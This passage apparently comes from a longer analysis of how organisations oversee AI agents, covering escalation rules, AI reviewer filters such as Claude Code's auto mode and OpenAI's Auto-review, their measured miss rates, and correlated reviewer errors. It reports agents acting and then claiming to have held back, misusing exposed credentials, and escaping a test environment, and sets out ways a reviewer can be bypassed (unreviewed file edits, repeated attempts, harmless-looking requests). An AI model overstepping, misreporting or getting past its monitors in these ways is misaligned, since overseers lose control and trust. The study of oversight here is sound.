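Suppose each layer earns 1.5 times as much as the one below, and a worker who did exactly what the top wanted would produce twice her wage in value. The firm then makes a profit of about 1,360 workers' wages with 10,000 workers and about 450 with 100,000, but loses about 114,000 with a million. Williamson concluded that the cumulative loss of control across layers limits the size of firms. The closer a is to 1, the larger the best size, and if a equals 1 the limit disappears.

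Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, points out that Williamson assumed the loss per layer without explaining it. Williamson also assumed that nothing makes up for the loss further down. A written specification can reach every layer in the same words, even if people read it differently, and a manager can skip the layers by reading some of the agents' results herself. The 66% is therefore more a warning about relying on reports alone than an estimate for any real company.

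Smaller spans do not necessarily help. A manager with fewer subordinates can give each more time, but the organisation then needs more layers (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015, *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*). With a span of five instead of ten, 10,000 agents need almost six layers instead of four, and more than twice as many reviewers. If each layer carries out 90% of the intentions passed to it with a span of ten, the smaller span gets more of the top's intentions to the agents only if it raises that share above about 93%.

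They also simulated a boss and an honest, obedient worker who slightly misunderstand each other. The boss's questions depend on what she already knows, so bad information leads her to ask worse questions. In eight of ten runs, control collapsed suddenly within 100 decision periods. The first version produced no collapse, which they considered unrealistic, so they made the distortion grow as information got worse. The collapse partly reflects that choice. They acknowledge that the model proves nothing, but it illustrates how someone who hears only her reviewers' reports might stop asking about the right things.

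### Whether the layers have to leak

Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, replied that the limit depends on how supervision works. In their model, as Mookherjee describes it, supervisors divide their time equally among their subordinates, so the more subordinates they have, the less likely they are to learn how hard any one of them worked. Anyone caught idling loses pay for the idle time, and everyone else gets full pay. If the owner supervises everybody herself, the firm cannot grow far, because the chance of catching anyone idling falls towards zero and people stop working. She can hire supervisors, but they will idle too unless somebody supervises them.

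Calvo and Wellisz found that the height of the hierarchy puts no limit on a firm's size if employees cannot tell when someone is monitoring them, but may limit it if they can. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn dispute this result, saying that it rests on "brave additional assumptions" and citing a 1981 paper by Camacho and White as a mathematical refutation.

The practical lesson holds for reviewers of AI work even if the theorem does not. A reviewer who knows that her manager rereads Friday's approvals has a reason to be careful on Fridays. If the manager plants faults that look like ordinary work, the reviewer has to be careful all week. This incentive works only on the human layers, because agents have no pay to lose. It also doesn't change the size of the pyramid, since each first-line reviewer can still oversee only a limited number of agents.

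### Passing up only the exceptions

*Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) describes a hierarchy in which production workers learn to handle the most common or easiest problems and pass the others to specialists in higher layers. This arrangement makes sense when it is hard to work out in advance who could solve a problem, because workers separate the easy cases from the hard ones by trying to solve them. Managers call the general practice management by exception, meaning that the person in charge sees only cases that depart from the routine.

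The specialists' workload is the number of results times the share that agents escalate times the time each case takes. If agents produce 10,000 results a day and escalate 2% of them, specialists receive 200 cases. At 15 minutes each, these take 50 hours, which requires nine people working six hours a day. Checking all 10,000 results at 7 minutes each would take about 195 people. If the nine specialists resolve 90% of their cases and escalate the other 20, and the next layer escalates 2 of those, the person at the top decides two cases a day.

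The workload at the top therefore depends on the rate of exceptions. If the rate stays at 2%, 100,000 results would need 84 people in the first human layer. To manage with nine, the company would have to reduce the rate to 0.2%. Escalation also doesn't save any of the time spent specifying tasks, so, like sampling, it is useful mainly where one definition covers many tasks.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) adds AI to Garicano's model. A firm can use computing power to apply an AI system's knowledge at scale, but each person's time is still limited, so specialists' hours become the scarce resource in the hierarchy.

 

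### Recognising a case that needs help

Escalation works only if whoever is at the lowest layer recognises the cases they cannot handle. If 250 of the 10,000 results need a person, but the agents' 200 escalations include only 150 of them, the other 100 are not escalated.

| | Agent escalates | Agent carries on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a person | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Agent could handle it | 50 | 9,700 | 9,750 |
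| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The specialists review their 200 cases but never see the 100 in which the agents made errors without detecting them. Three in four of the cases they review need a specialist, which should keep them more alert than reviewing results with almost no errors would.

Standard versions of Garicano's model assume nested knowledge, meaning that specialists can solve everything workers can and more. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops this assumption for people and machines, because each can solve some problems that the other cannot. An agent may therefore escalate a case that the person cannot solve either. It may also fail at something any person would find easy, so telling it to escalate "the hard cases" may not help.

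An agent also needs to know how much doubt justifies an escalation. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a rule. Let p be the probability that the agent is right, c the cost of a person's time on the case and w the cost of a mistake. Acting costs (1 − p) × w on average, so the agent should escalate when

p < 1 − c/w

If a check costs $4 and a faulty help page costs $200, the agent should escalate any page it is less than 98% sure is correct. This is Deming's 2% break-even rate applied to a single result instead of a batch. The rule fails if the agent misjudges how likely it is to be right. An agent that is right 90% of the time but believes it is right 99% of the time never escalates, and its mistakes cost an average of $20 a page, compared with $4 for a check.

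### How well AI agents know when to stop

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked eight models to predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, and then either to act on the prediction or to escalate. They gave each model a hint about how accurate a prediction in that case would be, and estimated the accuracy at which it escalated half the time. This threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and about 91% for GPT-5-nano, which is from the same company. Neither size nor design predicted the threshold, so a company that switches models may send its specialists far more cases, or far fewer. Models also overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition.

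After the researchers trained a small model to calculate the expected costs step by step, it made the right choice almost every time, even on a kind of decision it had not trained on. Without the hint about accuracy, it made up its own figure and was right about 84% of the time. The training had taught the model to apply the rule but not to judge its own reliability. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which proposes that a weaker model keep updating its estimate of success and hand over to a stronger one when that is worthwhile, likewise leaves open whether current models' estimates are accurate enough.

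In longer tasks, agents often fail to notice missing or unclear information that they should ask about. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed several pieces of essential information from each of 300 programming and database tasks, or made them unclear, and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated colleague. The four models they tested asked about between 14% and 61% of these gaps. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of them on database tasks, solved 91% of those tasks with full information and 39% when it had to work out what to ask. Between 43% and 74% of the models' questions were not about any of the gaps, and each of these would have taken a person's time. The tasks were designed so that an agent could not pass without resolving every gap.

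*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can tell tasks they should finish from tasks they should not, using 263 pairs of tasks that differed in one detail, such as a missing parameter or conflicting records. An agent that always carried on or always stopped would score zero on the pairs. The best of 17 models handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, models completed 81% of the tasks they should have completed and properly stopped or asked in 59% of the others, close to the 60% in the example above.

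Some of the failures would be easier for a supervisor to find than others. In about 18% of the runs where the agent should have stopped, it took no harmful action but did not say that anything was wrong. In about 20% it carried on, and in 2.6% it acted and then claimed to have held back. Some agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Agents were no more cautious on tasks that would change something than on tasks that only asked for information. Where the warning appeared during the work, 74% of the agents that failed to stop had already seen it in a tool's output.

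Noticing a problem and acting on it are evidently separate skills. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi et al., 2026) tested an agent running GPT-5.5 on 64 impossible or contradictory computer tasks, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 84% of the tasks, but it also stopped by the required procedure, for the right reason and without inventing a result, in only 41%. This score is strict, since an agent could fail by stopping in the wrong way. But the same gap has appeared outside the laboratory. The paper cites OpenAI's investigation of its agents' 2026 attack on Hugging Face, during which one agent acknowledged that using some exposed credentials might be unauthorised, but the activity continued.

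The researchers then adjusted the agent's instructions and the software around it, leaving the model unchanged. On the tasks used for tuning, the share of proper stops rose from 45% to 94%. On new customer-service tasks, similar tuning left it at 25%, while the share of feasible tasks that the agent completed fell from 59% to 28%. Tuning for both proper stops and task completion avoided that drop, but the gain in proper stops on new tasks was too small to be reliable. A company that simply tells its agents to escalate more may lose useful work without catching many more of the cases that need escalation.

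Most of these tests used models that newer ones have since overtaken, but better models will not necessarily stop more reliably. Liu and colleagues found that newer Claude and Gemini models stopped correctly more often than their predecessors, while newer models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families completed more tasks but stopped correctly less often.

The Decoder reports that in everyday use, Claude Code pauses to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it, and that it asks more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its pauses it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. These figures don't measure how often it should have paused and didn't. Choosing between approaches is also work the user put off when specifying the task, so the time it takes belongs in the human minutes per task.

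### What the people at the top still have to do

People have to write the escalation rules, including how serious a mistake would be, which the agent cannot know. The most dependable rules do not require the agent to judge its own ability. For example, software can send every refund above $500 to a person whether or not the agent has doubts. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, software around the agent, not the agent, filed the required stop report in 53 of the 64 blocked tasks. They gave the agent no credit for these because they were measuring its judgment, but the reports would satisfy a company that only wants the work to stop. However, real obstacles may be harder for software to detect than ones researchers planted, and fixed rules cover only what somebody foresaw.

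People also have to read some of the results that agents did not escalate, because reading the escalated cases does not uncover what the agents missed. In the example, about 1% of the 9,800 other results are faulty. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, reviewers have to read a random sample of about 290, which takes 34 hours on top of the 50 hours for the escalated cases. If the process is stable, a weekly sample may be enough. To find silent halts like those in Liu and colleagues' tests, reviewers have to start from the list of requests, just as they do to find dropped requests when sampling.

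Reviewers have to answer quickly enough that work does not stall. Fifty hours of cases would fill 93% of nine people's time, and cases wait a long time when reviewers are that busy, so the company would need about eleven people. If answers still take a day, the teams running the agents will be tempted to let the agents guess.

Writing the specialists' answers down as rules, as Mathews recommends for corrections, also reduces the number of exceptions, but the remaining cases will tend to be harder. If escalations fell from 200 a day to 100 but each took 25 minutes instead of 15, the specialists' work would fall only from 50 hours a day to about 42.

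## AI systems as first reviewers

Agents often fail to escalate cases they cannot handle because they don't recognise them. A company can have a separate AI system check every result or action and pass only the suspicious ones to a person. The system's capacity grows with the computing power the company buys, so it can keep up with volumes that no human team could. At the software company that set out to double its output, AI review came to cover 84% of pull requests while the share that people reviewed fell.

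### What reaches a person after the filter

Suppose agents take 10,000 actions in a day and 100 of them are bad. An AI reviewer catches 89% of the bad ones, the rate at which Anthropic's classifier blocked the dangerous commands that most of the 1,053 hired testers approved. It also wrongly flags 2% of the rest. (The 2% and the other worked figures in this section are illustrative unless the text names a source.)

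| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 89 | 11 | 100 |
| Acceptable | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 287 | 9,713 | 10,000 |

People see 287 cases, and 11 bad actions pass. At 7 minutes each, the flagged cases take 33 hours, compared with 1,167 hours for everything. If N is the number of actions, p the share that are bad, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the number of cases people see is

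N × (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

The filter raises the ceiling about 35-fold, but the number of cases people must review still grows in proportion to the number of actions, so ten times as many actions would mean 2,870 cases. Most of these cases are false alarms. At the original volume, catching all 100 bad actions would add only 11 cases, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.4% would remove 158.

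Better agents don't shorten the list much either. If only 10 actions in 10,000 were bad, people would still see about 209 cases, and 96% of them would be false alarms. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes security analysts who already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical ones. It adds that judging a flagged case can take expertise, for example when an agent at a bank may have discriminated against a client.

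People will also miss some of the bad actions the filter flags. If they recognise 80% of the 89 flagged, they stop 71, and 29 get through, including the 11 the filter missed. As with escalation, people also have to sample what the filter did not flag. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 11 bad actions there, they would have to read about 2,300 actions, eight times as many as the filter flagged.

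AI review also adds to computing costs. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's classifiers for detecting policy violations in its models' output once increased computing costs by 23%. The company cut this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a more expensive one only on what the first flagged.

### How Claude Code's auto mode checks an action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a filter of this type in detail. Auto mode replaces most of the permission prompts in the company's coding agent with automatic checks, which run in this order:

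1. A probe scans whatever the agent reads, such as web pages and command output, for text that tries to redirect it. If the probe finds any, it adds a warning for the agent.
2. When the agent proposes an action, fixed rules allow those that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files. Narrow permissions that the user has already granted also apply, but auto mode suspends any that are broad enough to allow almost any command.
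3. Edits to files inside the project folder go ahead without a check, because the user can review them later through version control.
4. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and the launching of further agents. The classifier is itself a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in this account). It first gives a quick yes or no, under instructions to err towards blocking.
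5. If the quick answer is to block, the model considers the same material again and reasons about it before the final decision.
6. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and returns control to the user. If it is running with no user present, it shuts down.

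The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, such as the text of a command. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that a persuasive excuse cannot sway the decision. It also removes the output of earlier actions, where an attacker could have planted instructions. As a result, the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

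Anthropic found that the classifier was worse at catching agents that overstepped when it was also given the explanations and output. It missed the fewest when given only the tool calls, but then it blocked things users had plainly asked for.

Most blocked actions therefore never reach a person. After a false alarm, the agent has to try again, which usually takes little extra work, and the user hears about it only if blocks accumulate. In the example above, people would see far fewer than 287 cases.

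### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured misses on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | False alarms | Real overstepping missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

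The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. If 100 of 10,000 actions were bad, the quick answer alone would flag about 935 actions and miss 7 bad ones. Both stages together would flag about 123 and miss 17.

The 17% miss rate is the more relevant one because it comes from actions an agent actually attempted, but with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 30%. Anthropic found that in most misses the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to the agent overwriting the project's shared history.

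Anthropic has since hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack the classifier with synthetic cases. Anthropic then changed the classifier and had Apollo test it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that these attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

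It also commissioned a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text to take over the agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. But an average of only 0.09% succeeded against its latest models without a reviewer, so the test provides little evidence of what the reviewer adds.

An independent test gave much worse results. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for server-maintenance work in which the user's aim was clear but the scope or the risk was not. In response, the agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of those it should have blocked. About 37% of the actions were file edits inside the project, which auto mode's classifier never receives. Of the 160 actions the classifier did examine, it missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked and wrongly flagged 31.9%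 of the acceptable ones. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often got the same effect by editing a file.

Ji and colleagues say that their results come from a different workload and do not contradict Anthropic's figures. They also ran the test before Anthropic's later changes. Still, at the rates they measured, a filter on the 10,000 actions would flag about 3,200 and let 70 of the 100 bad ones through. The classifier compares each action with what the user said, so a vague instruction gives it little to compare with. This favours narrow tasks with stated limits, and spending less time on the specification may lead to more misses and false alarms.

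### OpenAI's equivalent

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, an area of the computer where it can read and edit files but cannot reach the network or change anything outside. It normally has to ask the user before crossing that boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a mode in which a second agent reviews these requests instead. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied 7. Codex found a safer way in 4 of those 7 cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

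According to OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review*, OpenAI's reviewer sees the agent's visible messages and the output of its tools, both of which Anthropic withholds from its own reviewer. OpenAI's reviewer can also look things up itself, though it rarely does.

| | Anthropic's auto mode | OpenAI's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions checked | Most actions other than reading and project file edits | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary |
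| Withheld from the reviewer | Agent's explanations, tool output | Agent's hidden reasoning |
| False alarms | 0.4% of tool calls | 0.9% of boundary requests |
| Misses | 17% of real overstepping, 5.7% of synthetic leaks | 9.7% of synthetic overstepping, 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections |
| Control returns to a person | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

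The rates are not comparable, because each company built its own tests and OpenAI's overstepping cases are synthetic. OpenAI also counts as a false alarm any denial of an action that a user had approved. Since users approve many things without reading them, some of those denials may have been correct.

In both products, fixed boundaries do most of the filtering. OpenAI advises users who get too many reviews to change the sandbox's boundaries rather than teach the reviewer to approve routine requests. A boundary takes one person some time to set up and then applies to every action.

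Developers of an AI reviewer have to choose how many missed problems to accept in exchange for fewer false alarms. OpenAI explained in December 2025 that it had let its code-review agent catch somewhat fewer bugs so that developers would trust the comments they got. In its formula, a comment is worth making if the chance that it is right times the damage it prevents exceeds the cost of checking it plus the expected cost of a false alarm. Suppose a bug would cost $50, checking a comment costs $4, and a false alarm costs another $5 in lost trust. A comment with an 80% chance of being right is worth $35 on average, and one with a 5% chance loses about $6. The agent should not post the second comment, even though one in 20 such comments would identify a real bug.

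### Reviewers that fail on the same cases

A second AI reviewer costs little, so a company might add one to catch what the first misses. Suppose each misses 10% of faulty results. If their misses are independent, both miss 1%, and one faulty result in 100 escapes. If they fail on exactly the same cases, ten escape, and the second reviewer has added nothing. Between these extremes, with a miss rate m and a correlation ρ between the two reviewers' errors, the chance that both miss is

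m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

| Correlation | Faulty results that escape, per 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.21 | 2.9 |
| 0.56 | 6 |
| 1 | 10 |

The two middle values come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which language models judged which of two answers was better. Five small, openly available models, each used with two kinds of prompt, served as ten judges, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.21. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

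Hossain and colleagues convert this into a number of independent judges. If n is the number of judges,

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The ten small judges provide as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would, and the three leading ones as much as 1.4. Adding more judges can't raise this effective number above 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between judges. For the leading models, that limit is about 1.8. The effective number measures how much evidence the judges' agreement provides, but it doesn't predict how often a majority vote is right.

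Earlier work had already found that older models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard (33% expected by chance) and 42% on another (13% expected by chance). Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and between accurate models, even those from different companies. Some of the overlap may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, but reviewers also encounter tempting errors.

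Shared mistakes also distort the marks that models give each other. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges mark the answers of 39 models. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges favoured models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after Goel and colleagues allowed for accuracy.

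Using a different type of judge may not help. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors made by another kind of automated judge.

For delegated work, the most important correlation is between the agent's judgments and its reviewer's. Anthropic swapped in the dangerous commands it showed its testers, so the agent had not proposed them itself. A Claude model is more likely to approve an action that another Claude model chose. That may be one reason the classifier missed 17% of the real overstepping but only 11% of the planted commands, though Anthropic used different cases and probably different versions of the classifier.

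### When the reviewer is weaker than the agent

A company whose reviewer costs less to run than its agents often has a weaker system checking a stronger one. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models this as a game between an overseer and the system it oversees, using Elo ratings as in chess. A player's rating in a particular game rises with its general capability, but only between a lower limit, below which it cannot play properly, and an upper limit, above which more capability no longer helps.

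Engels and colleagues then considered oversight in steps, in which a trusted system oversees a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. Smaller steps are each more likely to succeed, but every step has to succeed, so the risk of failure accumulates, much as control weakens with each added layer of managers. They therefore calculated the best number of steps for a given gap in capability.

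"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" applies its theory to four games, with a final system 400 Elo points above the first overseer, a gap at which the stronger player ordinarily wins about ten games in eleven. Oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debate game, 13.5% in Mafia (a party game about hidden roles), 10.0% in a game about finding a deliberately hidden flaw in code, and 9.4% in a wargame. The rates fell further for stronger systems. Because the overseen system was trying to win, these games are a much harder test than overseeing an agent that oversteps while trying to help, and are more relevant to an agent that hides what it is doing.

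Later research suggests that weaker reviewers have both a drawback and an advantage. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at spotting risk and at working out what the user wanted. But Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small ones. Suppose a leading model misses 8% of faulty results. Adding a second leading model, with the same miss rate and a correlation of 0.56, leaves 4.8 of every 100 faults undetected. Adding a small model that misses 34% leaves only 3.6. But if the small model wrongly flags good work as often as it misses faults, it would flag about a third of that work, and people could spend a great deal of time checking it.

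### How an agent can get past its reviewer

A reviewer can miss a harmful action because the action is never sent to it. Auto-review checks only requests to cross the sandbox boundary, so it does not catch harm done inside the sandbox, just as auto mode does not review edits to project files. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that Auto-review does not protect against a model that hides its intentions, since such a model could make a request that looks harmless. They do not expect such systems ever to offer a guarantee, and their testers found cases in which the reviewer could be misled into approving commands.

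A reviewer is also less reliable against repeated attempts. If it misses 11% of bad actions and each attempt is independent, an agent that tries three times has a 30% chance of getting one through. Both products limit the number of denials for this reason, and both tell the agent not to seek the same result another way. OpenAI also monitors Codex for attempts to game the reviewer.

### Whether a person has to make the last check

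Naito, who proposed limiting what institutions accept for review, argues that AI review does not remove the capacity limit. In Naito's view, a system that is sometimes wrong has to be checked itself. If another AI system checks it, that system needs checking too, and so on until the chain reaches a person, whose time is limited. Where the law or an institution holds a person responsible, approving work because an unchecked AI system passed it means certifying something that nobody has reviewed. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* makes the related objection that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence because the systems share blind spots.

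The developers compare AI review with what people do in practice. Anthropic reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual approval on every measure it tested. Trębacz and colleagues argue that constant prompts make users less safe, because people who tire of them turn off the restrictions or approve commands they don't understand. But Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who examines every action.

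Naito argues that in fields where errors do severe harm, the number of serious failures is what matters, so it is not enough for machines to err less often than people. If AI triples the applications to a regulator and better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half. The argument is weaker for a company, which controls its own volume of work. Naito also limits it to work whose correctness no mechanical check can settle. That excludes much software, because tests can partly settle whether software is correct.

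His regress does end with a person, but she need not repeat the reviewer's work. She can test the reviewer on cases whose answers she knows, and the time this takes does not grow with the number of actions. If the reviewer catches all 59 bad actions in a test, she can be 95% confident, by the sampling formula, that it misses fewer than 5% of actions like them. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted examples for a similar purpose, to learn which mistakes the judges share.

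Such a test shows how often the reviewer fails, but it cannot show that the reviewer was right about a particular case, so a judge or patent examiner who has to answer for each decision would still have to read the file. The test also has to be repeated after each change to the agent or the reviewer, and realistic bad actions are hard to collect. Anthropic had only 52 because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone then has to notice it.

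## Whether the ceiling forces wider mandates

Sampling, escalation and AI reviewers all reduce the time people spend checking, but someone still has to define the work and answer for the result. Once that person's day is full, the obvious way to get more done is to hand over more work with each instruction. The strength of this argument for wider mandates depends on how much human time a bigger task saves.

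### What a bigger task saves

Larger tasks spread the fixed part of human time over more work, as in the arithmetic of the ceiling, but the gain levels off. Splitting that time into specification and checking shows what is left to save. Let T be the number of minutes a piece of work would take a person. She spends s minutes specifying it and b + aT minutes checking the result, where b is the fixed time for opening it and remembering what it was for, and a is the checking time for each minute the job would have taken. The work she completes per minute of her own time is

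T / (s + b + aT)

Suppose s is 5, b is 2 and a is 0.1. (Worked figures in this section are illustrative unless the text names a source.) A one-hour task then takes 13 minutes of her time, 54% of it fixed, and she completes 4.6 minutes of work per minute of her own. An eight-hour task takes 55 minutes, 13% of it fixed, and her rate rises to 8.7. A week-long task raises the rate by only another 11%, and no task length can bring it to 10, because lengthening the task only reduces the fixed time per minute of work. To reach 10 or more, she has to inspect less of each unit of work. Halving a to 0.05 raises the rate on the eight-hour task to 15.5.

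She can also save some of the fixed time she spends on each task without giving any agent a longer job. If ten one-hour tasks are so alike that one instruction covers them and she checks them together, they take 67 minutes of her time. She then gets about 9 minutes of agent work for each minute of her own, the same as from one ten-hour task.

Both calculations assume that 5 minutes of instruction can specify a whole day's work. If an eight-hour task consists of eight unrelated jobs, she needs eight specifications, and her output falls to 5.3. A long task with a short specification therefore has to be repetitive, have an end result she can state briefly, or leave many choices to the agent. She could split a repetitive task into a batch of narrow ones. Only the last kind requires her to let the agent interpret the goal more freely.

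Agents also fail more often on longer work. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5, a model that newer ones have since overtaken, completes half of the tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Suppose the chance of success halves with every five hours of work, and the person discards any result that fails her check. Her output per minute is then

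2^(−T/300) × T / (7 + 0.1T)

Output is 4.0 for one-hour tasks and 2.9 for eight-hour tasks, with a peak of 4.8 at about 2 hours 20 minutes. If agents could handle tasks ten times as long at the same success rate, output would peak at 7.8, for tasks of between eight and nine hours. So the pressure to lengthen tasks grows as agents improve, but at any given time there is a length beyond which she loses more to failures than she saves on the fixed attention each task requires. METR's tests involve no human interaction, whereas in practice she could step in and rescue some of the failures.

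### How overload hands over control

People can lose control of delegated work without ever agreeing to a wider mandate. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. Real authority goes to whoever has the information, because a manager who knows too little to judge a proposal will tend to approve it, and the subordinate has then made the decision. They list overload among the causes of this shift in control, along with lenient rules and urgency.

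If a reviewer has time to form her own view of 30 results a day but approves 120, the agents in effect decide the other 90. Their real authority has grown even though their permissions have not changed. This can happen when a manager refuses to widen mandates but keeps adding narrow tasks.

In the economists' theory, the loss of control has a benefit, because subordinates show more initiative when they expect less interference and an overloaded manager can't interfere much. Aghion and Tirole find that, in a sense, the best-designed organisation is always overloaded. Much of that benefit disappears with AI agents, since a busy supervisor gives an agent no reason to try harder. The supervisor still saves time, and she may gain when the agent knows more about a problem than she does, but she loses just as much control.

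Another argument concerns the value of letting AI systems act at all. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern considers a proposal to keep AI safe by limiting it to tasks such as classification and prediction, while people approve and carry out every action. He argues that these "tool AIs" will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than systems that act on their own and learn from their actions.

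The model shows the loss of efficiency clearly. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions for each hour of work, and a person spends 10 seconds approving each one. This adds about 17 minutes to the 13 she already spends on a one-hour task, and cuts her output from 4.6 to 2.0 hours of agent work per hour of her time. Even on very long tasks, her output could not exceed 2.6. The claim about intelligence is more doubtful. Gwern bases it on the idea that every problem is fundamentally one of learning by acting and receiving rewards. One reply is that a model gets most of its ability from learning to predict a fixed body of data, so tools and agents may specialise instead of competing.

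Even if Gwern is right on both counts, it doesn't follow that agents need wide mandates. An agent that corrects a single help page acts on its own and still has a narrow task. His argument counts against having a person approve every action, which few advocates of narrow tasks propose.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that AI companies make their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. It warns that training for effectiveness tends to produce more driven systems, whatever the developers intend. For example, OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. An agent may therefore exceed its narrow mandate even if nobody has widened it.

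### Why companies might stop checking

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu sort work by whether it is cheap to automate and whether people can afford to verify it. They place work that is cheap to automate in the "safe industrial zone" if it is affordable to verify, and in the "runaway risk zone" if it is not. They point out that people could verify the output of the first popular AI products, such as chat and image generation, in seconds. As agents take on longer tasks with higher stakes, more work moves into the runaway risk zone.

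A company may find it profitable to skip checks because other people bear some of the harm. Suppose a check costs $60 and one result in 20 is faulty. Each fault costs the company $400 and its customers $2,000. The company skips the check because that saves it $60 and costs it an average of $20 in faults. Its customers lose an average of $100 per result. If the law made the company pay for all the damage, each unchecked result would cost it $120 on average, and it would check. Catalini, Hui and Wu recommend liability rules of this kind, together with public investment in the data and tools that verification needs.

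They also expect the supply of capable checkers to shrink. Automating entry-level work removes the practice through which juniors become experts, and the remaining experts turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them. If this is right, the oversight ceiling will fall over time at companies that do nothing about it.

In their theory, the economists assume that agents already act "with broad agency rather than narrow instructions", and they explain why people would fail to verify the results. The incentive to skip checks also applies to narrow tasks, since a company can skip them on a hundred small results as easily as on one large one. Competition gives companies a reason to check less, but it doesn't determine how big each task will be.

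### What users do as they gain experience

Records from Claude Code show that most people were still giving brief instructions and getting quick answers. In February, Anthropic reported a rise in the agent's uninterrupted working time, but only for the longest turn in every thousand, where a turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The longest turns grew smoothly across model releases, and Anthropic infers that existing models could already handle more independence than people gave them. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter again, while the number of users doubled in about a month.

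Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The more experienced group also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have shifted from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

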